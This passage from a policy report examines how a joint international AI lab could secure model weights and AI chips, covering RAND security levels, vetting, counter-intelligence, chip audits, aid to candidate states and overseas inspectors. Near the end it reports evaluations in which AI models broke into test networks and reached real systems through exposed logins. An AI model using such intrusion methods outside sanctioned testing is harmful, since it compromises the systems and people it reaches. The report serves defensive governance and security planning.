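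| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, occasional tests of employees' integrity, four layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

A joint AI lab would presumably attract state spies, so it would need level 4 or 5. RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about the lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures could stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Other experts might therefore reject an assessor's judgment that a site had reached level 5.

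*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top level into more detailed requirements. It is a first draft for companies that want to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group behind the draft includes people from AI companies, chip suppliers and data centres, as well as national security leaders.

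Under the draft, the lab would keep its most important weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection. The enclave's hardware would also limit how fast data could leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the connection can carry only one megabyte a second, a thief who had beaten every other defence would still need about 23 days to copy them, which would give the guards time to notice. The limit would also hinder legitimate work. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across distant sites may be infeasible.

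Forethought would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States. If no single training run can use several sites, the largest run would probably have to take place in one country, which is awkward for a lab with several host countries. Each site could still train smaller models or run finished ones. Belfield prefers a single cluster for similar reasons, including efficiency and security.

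RAND has also extended the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are in employees' heads as well as in code and documents. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the original RAND study, proposes a national effort to bring American AI systems up to the top level.

All of these levels rate computer systems and the organisations that run them, not countries. A candidate state could host an excellent data centre and still have a security service that leaks, so a joint AI lab would need separate requirements for governments.

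### What only a government can supply

The lab can encrypt its model weights, isolate its network and decide who may enter the building, but its member governments would have to do five other things.

The first requirement is **vetting**. The level 5 draft has five tiers of staff checks, with interviews of applicants and their references at the top. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest that private companies can feasibly get to a government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough. A company cannot search an intelligence service's files, and it may lack the legal right to ask some of the questions. Belfield notes that government vetting can cover a person's finances, drug use and sexual preferences, and that an American company cannot legally turn away non-citizens unless the government requires it to. A candidate state may therefore need a new law before it can vet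 anyone properly.

Vetting also fails to catch some spies. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. Other spies in the project were American, so excluding allies would still have left spies in it.

Governments also need **counter-intelligence**, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies. RAND's list of threats includes bribery, extortion and placing a spy among the job applicants. The lab may notice that an engineer is copying unusual files, but it cannot follow the foreign diplomat who regularly meets that engineer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for continuing intelligence sharing and joint analysis between security agencies and AI companies, which requires an agency that has relevant intelligence to share.

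A competent security service can also be a threat. RAND warns that its analysis understates the danger in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for domestic operations. Such a service might protect the lab's model weights from foreign spies but copy them for its own government, and training would make it better at both.

A state that hosts the lab's computers must provide **secure sites and power**. The level 5 draft borrows from American rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, including shielding against escaping radio signals and double doors that admit one person at a time. Guards can stop a burglar, but a site needs the state's protection against a military takeover, which RAND also lists as a threat. Few candidates could spare the five gigawatts that Belfield estimates the data centre for the largest training run could need by 2030,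 which is about as much as a city of a million people needs.

Somebody also has to certify the site. Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager can do this, so the people responsible for the site's security would also certify it. Officials from another member state would be a better choice for a joint lab.

After an attack, the lab can disconnect its machines and work out what happened on its network. The government's part of **incident response** is to trace the attackers, search their homes, arrest them and warn the other members. Warning the other members may be the hardest part, because a stolen model would be at least as embarrassing as stolen uranium, and many countries that received American radiation detectors did not regularly report what the detectors found.

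Finally, governments have to control **re-exports of AI chips**. Members of Forethought's project would be allowed to buy the most advanced chips. In Belfield's plan, participants might have to join a separate agreement on chip exports. Both plans make membership attractive to honest governments and to trading companies that want to resell chips to countries that cannot buy them.

### Chips that move on

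A candidate that already has good strategic trade controls can use the same laws, licensing office and customs service for AI chips, but chips raise some extra problems. Suppose a company in the candidate state buys 10,000 chips for a local data centre. The building exists and the company is genuine, so officials approve the import. Six months later, the company ships 500 of the chips to a forbidden buyer. Officials made no mistake when they checked the order, but they would discover the diversion only if somebody went back to count the chips.

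Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording who holds it, and carrying out random audits. The auditors would need to check only a sample. If 500 of 10,000 registered chips were missing, an auditor who asked to see 60 chosen at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gone. A small team could do this in a few days if the government let it in and the company holding the chips could not choose which ones to show.

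Customs officers would also miss a foreign customer who rented the chips over the internet, since nothing would cross the border. Belfield therefore proposes that governments require reports on large data centres and large foreign computing jobs. Control is somewhat easier because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few suppliers could record most first sales, but they cannot easily track a server through repeated resales.

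The number of chips that reach forbidden buyers through third countries is uncertain. The State Department recently expressed concern about smuggling networks in Taiwan but gave no figures. The American company visits of 2008 to 2010 show that sensitive goods take such routes, but those visits took place long before the United States restricted AI chips.

### What a candidate can learn or buy

A candidate could meet some of these requirements within a year, while others depend on institutions that take much longer to change.

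| | Officials can learn in months | The state can buy | Depends on courts, intelligence services or political will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | How to interview applicants and check references | Software and more investigators | Reliable files, and a law that allows intrusive questions |
| Counter-intelligence | How to brief staff about recruitment attempts | Equipment for finding listening devices | A service that can catch spies and leaves the lab alone |
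| Sites and power | Guarding and inspection routines | Shielded buildings, generators, computers | Protection from the state's own forces, and priority for electricity in a shortage |
| Incident response | Drills and the preservation of evidence | Monitoring tools and outside specialists | Prosecuting the attackers and telling other members |
| Chip re-exports | How to recognise controlled chips and audit a data centre | A registry and inspection staff | Refusing profitable orders and punishing smugglers |

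The skills in the first column are similar to those EU and American trainers already teach, and the results would probably be similar too. A vetting officer can learn to interview well in a few months, but the interview is much less useful if the police files are incomplete or someone has bribed a clerk to remove a page.

Money can solve more problems here than in most export-control offices, because much of the security depends on buildings and machines. But some of the equipment does not exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that commercial AI chips still fell short of level 5. For example, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended partly on a separate processor, and the makers' security plans did not cover attackers with physical access to the hardware. A state that began today might have to wait for suppliers to design what it needs. *AI Security Priorities*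 suggests that American companies could use the secure computing sites of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, but most candidate states have no equivalent sites to lend.

Courts matter for nearly every requirement. The level 5 draft restricts what some employees may do after they leave, but those restrictions have little effect if no judge will enforce them. Prosecutors also need a way to try a spy without revealing the stolen secret in open court. Court reform in the Western Balkans has been slow despite years of EU aid, which suggests that a candidate is unlikely to fix weak courts quickly, even with outside help.

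Requirements could also rise after a state joins. Petropoulos and colleagues want the lab to decide beforehand which advances in AI should trigger wider security clearances and stricter vetting. A state that joined while the work was fairly harmless might then need a working vetting service within months. The lab could judge candidates against the later standard at admission, or admit them as partial members until they meet it.

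### If the weights stay in a few host states

Most members do not need to hold the model's weights to benefit from the lab. They can send questions to a model that runs in another country, as customers of AI companies do. Members would then need very different levels of security, depending on whether they hold the weights.

| What the member does | What its government has to supply |
|---|---|
| Hosts the weights | All five requirements, at level 4 or 5 |
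| Sends staff to a host state | Background records for vetting, and help with counter-intelligence |
| Buys advanced chips | Control of re-exports, including audits |
| Only uses the models remotely | Checks on who has an account, and action against misuse |

A state that only uses the models still has to watch its users, but it doesn't need a shielded building, a five-gigawatt power supply or a police unit trained to recover stolen weights. A customer could copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training a new model on its answers, which RAND's list of attacks calls "distillation". The lab can detect much of this itself by monitoring and limiting accounts.

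Limits on data transfers cannot stop an engineer from a member state who works at the host's site from carrying ideas home. Petropoulos and colleagues count this as a benefit of membership, because scientists would take new techniques back to their own institutions, but it could also expose methods the lab may want to protect. The members would have to decide which ideas staff may take home. The host can vet the engineer, but most of the relevant records are probably in the engineer's own country.

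Belfield also considers sending copies of the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each participating country. This would make the models faster to use and give allies more independence, but every copy would need its own protection, and each additional copy would raise the risk of theft. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each site had a 2 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 6 percent with three sites and about 26 percent with fifteen.

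Forethought also proposes giving more countries control by encrypting the weights and dividing them among the nine founders, if the technology allows it. Six founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights, and a thief would have to steal from six governments to obtain the stored weights. Even if four founders had poor security, the thief would still need parts from two others. But an attacker could destroy the weights by reaching only four founders, unless the lab kept spare copies. Dividing the weights would not protect a copy that is already running, because the chips have to decrypt it, so the data centres would need the highest protection in any case.

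MacAskill proposes dividing the weights and giving all the founders access to switches that can shut down the data centres, to stop the United States from taking over the project once AGI is built. A member that only uses the models remotely has neither safeguard. It can join with a much weaker security service, but the host can cut off its access at any time. Belfield expects allies in that position to rely on what they negotiated before joining and on the threat to leave. The Netherlands could use that threat effectively because the chip industry needs machines made by the Dutch company ASML. A small candidate with no chip industry and little money would have much less to bargain with.

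## Should a joint AI lab pay for its candidates' security?

A joint AI lab should probably pay for some of its candidates' security. The best uses of the money are controls on AI chips and ordinary computer security, because these make smuggling and theft harder even if the candidate never joins. There is much less reason to prepare a state with a poor security service to hold model weights, since the lab can keep them elsewhere. The cost would be small for the lab, but time is a harder problem because AI is improving faster than most governments can train people.

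### Reasons to pay

A spy trying to steal the model weights will target the member that guards them worst. Suppose three members hold copies, and a skilled spy would have a 20 percent chance of success against the first, 8 percent against the second and 5 percent against the third. If the lab pays to cut the first figure to 4 percent, the spy's best chance falls only to 8 percent, because the second member is now the easiest target. The money spent taking the first figure below 8 percent achieves nothing until the second member improves too. The lab should therefore compare security across all its members and candidates before spending, and may find that an existing member needs the help most.

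A theft could do so much harm that paying for a candidate's security could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost of their European lab at €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. If a theft cost the members €30 billion, spending €30 million on one candidate would pay for itself by cutting the chance of a theft by 0.1 percentage points. The real loss is hard to estimate. The members would still have their own copy of the weights, but Forethought worries that a thief would use the stolen copy to build a more advanced system unsafely.

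Both calculations assume that the weak state holds something worth stealing. Members can avoid the risk of theft without spending anything by refusing the candidate or giving it only remote access. The argument for paying is therefore strongest for states that will buy advanced chips or send staff to the lab in any case.

Without aid, the security standard would also be partly a test of wealth. A poor state with honest officials could fail because it has no engineers. Forethought's plan would make exclusion less harmful, because countries that stay outside but agree not to train frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the lab's models and a share of its equity. They would probably have no seat on the board, since Forethought reserves seats for countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. Many poor states would miss that threshold even as members, so paying for their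 security would let them join but wouldn't give them much say.

The lab would also learn how a candidate handles security before sharing any secrets with it. Advisers who spend a year with the candidate's staff find out, for example, whether anyone reads the security logs. The candidate may be less keen on this, because a list of its weaknesses would be valuable to the other members' intelligence services. A sensible government would restrict what the advisers could see and take home.

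### Objections and replies

A ministry that was about to hire two engineers may hold off if it hears that the lab might pay for them. The lab can weaken this incentive to wait by paying only for what goes beyond a minimum. It can also pay part of the bill and count what the candidate spent before it applied as part of the candidate's share, so that states that start early lose nothing. The poorest candidates may be unable to meet even the minimum, a problem EU twinning has with offices that have almost no staff. The lab could ask these candidates to pay a smaller share.

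Training might also reveal the lab's own defences, since an official who learns how the lab detects large data transfers could sell that knowledge. But RAND's five security levels and the draft standard for the highest one are public, and trainers can teach from them without describing a real site. Candidates also need much help with ordinary precautions. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that AI models from four companies reached real-world systems during security tests over the summer. In most cases they used basic means, such as login details that someone had left exposed. A course on protecting passwords reveals nothing about the lab. A resident adviser is a bigger risk, because local staff will ask how the lab solved the same problem, so the lab could use advisers who have never worked on its security.

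The objection about pressure to admit is harder to answer. Nobody has shown that the European Commission approved a candidate because the Commission had paid for the candidate's reforms, but the studies could not rule out a mild bias. In a lab, some of the pressure would come from the candidate. A government that has passed an unpopular vetting law and sent its staff on every course will feel that it has earned a place. To limit this pressure, the lab can publish its tests at the start, make clear that aid carries no promise of admission, and leave the spending to people who have no vote on admission. It would still have to admit some of the states it helped, or others would stop accepting the help.

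A candidate that never joins keeps what it learned, which matters more for some skills than others. Customs officers who can recognise AI chips are useful to the lab's members even in a state that stays outside, because smugglers might otherwise ship chips through it. Counter-intelligence training is riskier, because a security service could use it against the lab. The lab should therefore pay for customs training before admission and delay counter-intelligence training until afterwards. The members' own agencies should preferably provide the latter, since they have experience in deciding whom to trust. The lab can lend expensive equipment and ask for it back if the candidate doesn't join.

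Forethought notes that having more actors in a project could make its information harder to protect. Aid can't remove this risk, which remains even when all of them are well trained.

### How much it would cost

Petropoulos and colleagues budget €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. About €25 billion of that would go to data centres, leaving €5 billion to €10 billion for everything else. Spending 1 percent of the total on security aid, or €300 million to €350 million, would take between 3.5 and 6 percent of the remainder, a cut that research directors would notice.

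It would still be far more than existing programmes spend.

| | Money | Period | Who receives help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of the lab's budget | €300 million to €350 million | 3 years | The lab's candidates |
| A recent Albanian twinning project | €1 million to €2 million | Up to 3 years | One administration |
| The EU's dual-use programme, P2P | €6 million | About 3 years | 51 countries and territories |
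| The EU's arms-export project, COARM | €2.1 million | 3 years | 23 countries |
| EXBS in 2016 | $58.7 million | 1 year | More than 60 countries |

The lower figure would pay for 150 twinning projects at €2 million each, or fifteen for each of ten candidates. An administration short of engineers would not have the staff to take part in that many. EXBS had a similar problem around 2001, when it received more money than it could use. A more realistic budget might give each candidate three projects at €2 million each and another €5 million for equipment and software. These figures are invented, but they add up to €110 million across all ten, about a third of 1 percent of the lab's budget.

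Neither sum would cover much of the cost of a site for the model weights. Data centres cost billions, and Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that countries hosting them could finance their own infrastructure. One percent is far too little for hosts, though it is plenty for candidates that will buy chips or use the models remotely.

A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the budget. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. One percent of that is $10 billion, but the candidates wouldn't have more officials to train just because the training run cost more. The lab would do better to add up the cost of what each candidate needs.

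The lab should also plan beyond the first three years. Petropoulos and colleagues note that AI chips last about four years on average, and that members of CERN, the European physics laboratory, commit to financing it for at least seven years. If the lab stopped paying after three years, it could repeat the United States' mistake of delivering detectors without money to maintain them.

### Would the training be out of date by the end?

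A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow about a hundredfold (6.7 doublings) during a 24-month training project. An EU twinning project can take almost eleven months to get from the call for proposals to the first course, and time horizons would grow about eightfold in that period.

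The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a 10 percent error, there would still be between six and seven and a half doublings in 24 months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

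It is less clear what a hundredfold increase means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same increase in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's best models have horizons of up to 27 hours, well past that easier range, so at least their progress is not due to it.

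Even so, a security standard need not become a hundred times stricter. Time horizons do not measure how well a model can bribe a guard or get through a double door. If the lab's hardware limits how fast data can leave, a clever thief still has to wait weeks for a full copy of the weights. Requirements for background checks and locked buildings will probably go out of date slowly.

Computer defences age much faster. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks when the safeguards that stop the models from hacking are switched off. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time broken into a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted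 way in. Both models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. A candidate whose network could keep out the best model in April might fail the same test in December without having done anything wrong.

According to Martin, software makers have issued security fixes at a record rate since June, but nobody has yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. A senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless expects AI to favour attackers, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. fromIT, a small British security firm, reports in *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* that the NCSC now considers risk assessments from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. The NCSC has offered no new advice, but it wants organisations to act faster on what it already recommends.

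This is fairly good news for a training programme, since the basic lessons still hold. But the lab should avoid fixing the pass mark when the project starts, as EU twinning does with its mandatory results, because it could then spend two years helping a candidate meet an obsolete standard. It could instead require that a candidate's network withstand the best attacking models available on the day of the test, and repeat the test every few months, including after admission. A standard that keeps changing is unfair to the candidate in a way, but existing members would have to meet it too.

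### Other ways to pay, or to need less help

The lab does not have to pay for the help itself, and some arrangements would reduce how much help candidates need.

| Arrangement | Who helps | Who judges | Who decides on admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates pay | Consultants or governments the candidate chooses | The lab's assessors | The members |
| Existing donors pay | EU and US programmes | The lab's assessors | The members, some of which are also donors |
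| A separate trust fund pays | Advisers hired by the fund | The lab's assessors, who do not work for the fund | The members; the fund decides only on grants |
| Payment follows verified results | Anyone the candidate chooses | One team checks results for payment, another for admission | The members |
| A few host states keep the weights | Hosts prepare themselves; others need little help | The lab's assessors, who are strictest with hosts | The members |
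| The lab posts its own inspectors | Someone other than the inspectors | Inspectors report what they find; assessors give the verdict | The members |

If **candidates pay**, they have no reason to wait for a grant, and the lab has no investment to protect. Rich countries already pay to join joint research. Canada contributed €99.3 million to take part in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, according to Petropoulos and colleagues. The lab they propose would also charge both full and partial members. Requiring candidates to pay would work for a country like Canada but exclude many others. Either way, candidates should pay their assessment fees to the lab and should not choose the assessor. Otherwise, they would have the same influence over the assessor that a company has over its auditor.

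**Existing donors** could start soonest. The State Department has already offered money for similar work in the Gulf, and customs officers trained by EXBS, its export-control program, need only a short extra course on chips. But donors have their own priorities and can stop suddenly, as the United States did when it froze aid in 2025. Even if the donor is separate from the lab, the same government may have power in both. Under Forethought's plan the United States would hold 52 percent of the lab's votes, so a candidate trained by the State Department would have the same government voting on its admission.

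A **trust fund** would avoid relying on one donor. Members would pay into it for several years at a time, and its staff would lose nothing if the lab turned a candidate down. The same governments would probably sit on the boards of both the fund and the lab, so they should at least send different people. The fund would need time to hire staff and write rules, so the lab might have to rely on existing donors at first.

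**Paying for verified results** suits anything an outsider can test, such as whether a data centre can account for its chips. The lab could pay half when the candidate passes and half when it passes again a year later, which would reward keeping trained staff. A poor candidate would need an advance to get started. Paying this way also makes the assessor's job harder, because a candidate that fails a test now loses money as well as time. The people who approve payments should therefore not also write the report on admission.

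Keeping the weights in a few host states would save more money than the other options, but it has the political drawback that the hosts could cut off the other states' access. Some candidates might accept this for a few years and then ask to become hosts, and the lab would have to decide whether to help them.

### Inspectors who live abroad

The closest existing model for the lab's own inspectors is the US export control officer. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security posts these officers to embassies and consulates. They carry out "end-use checks", the company visits that GAO reviewed in 2012. They also explain American rules to local companies and work with the host government.

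The United States has few export control officers abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* counted 12 in ten cities, including Dubai, Singapore and Istanbul, and asked for 18 more. In July 2026 Kessler (2026), who runs the bureau, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that it wanted to increase its enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), the 40 extra posts are for export control officers, who would monitor how buyers use American goods and stop illegal transfers at their source. Kessler also mentioned a recent indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

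The bureau completed more than 1,440 checks in 60 countries in a year. If the 12 officers had done them all, each would have made about one visit every two working days, but agents based in the United States also travel to countries without an officer. Congresswoman Kamlager-Dove (2026) says there are dozens of such countries, and her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* would require at least 30 officers.

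These officers should also check goods exported without a licence. In the 13 transshipment countries that GAO studied, about 94 percent of the bad results came from exports made without a licence. Some of those goods had passed illegally through Hong Kong to Iran and ended up in roadside bombs in Iraq. An inspector who checked only the exports that a candidate's licensing office had approved would probably miss most of the problem.

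A lab could afford this. The bureau asked for $106 million to fill 226 enforcement posts, or about $470,000 each. Its request also lists $19.5 million for overseas enforcement, which is about $650,000 per officer if the money covers only the 30 officers it wanted. At those rates, 40 inspectors would cost between $19 million and $26 million a year, well under 1 percent of the lab's budget. Because the inspectors would stay after a country joined, they could also notice if its controls got worse.

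Inspectors can count chips and look at server rooms, but they cannot tell whether the local security service is reading an engineer's messages. Inspections also need to be backed by penalties. A foreign company that fails a check can lose its access to American goods. For a joint lab, Petropoulos and colleagues suggest a range of penalties, from suspending a member's vote to restricting its access to sensitive technology and, for serious breaches, expelling it.

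Inspections would be politically harder for the lab than for the American officers, who work for one government and check companies in other countries, because the lab's inspectors would be checking the governments that pay them. Half of the computing power in Forethought's plan would be in the United States, and a small candidate could fairly ask whether the inspectors would visit those sites too. If the United States refused inspections, other members would have a good excuse to refuse them as well.

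### Who would do what

Petropoulos and colleagues already divide up some of the security work. The lab's leaders and an independent board of experts would write the security rules, and the members' representatives would approve them. The experts and a Director of Security would then make sure staff followed the rules every day.

The Director of Security would also be a sensible choice to put in charge of assessing candidates. A director who would be blamed for a leak, and who gains little from a new member's fee, has good reason to be strict. The director might be too strict, however, because security chiefs are rarely blamed when a candidate never joins. The members should therefore be able to overrule the director if they give their reasons in writing.

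A trust fund would be the best way to provide this help in the long term, as long as its advisers did not assess any state they had recently advised. The applicant's champion could help with laws and introductions. Inspectors would identify problems and leave the advisers to help fix them.

Suppose the candidate with two licensing clerks and no engineer now wants to buy advanced chips and use the lab's models remotely. In the first month, assessors ask a local data centre to show them 60 randomly chosen chips, and it can find only 41. They also send the licensing office an order from a trading company with no factory or website, and the office approves it. The trust fund agrees to pay for an engineer, a chip registry and a year of training. The government hires two more clerks and passes a law that allows audits.

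A year later the data centre can account for all 60 chips, and the registry withstands an attack by the newest models. The assessors then send another suspicious order, this time in the name of a company close to the ruling party. The engineer recommends refusing it, but the minister approves it. The fund stops paying for licensing courses because the office clearly knows how to handle such orders. The members vote to keep the candidate out for now. They have lost a few million euros, but the state still has customs officers who can recognise an AI chip.
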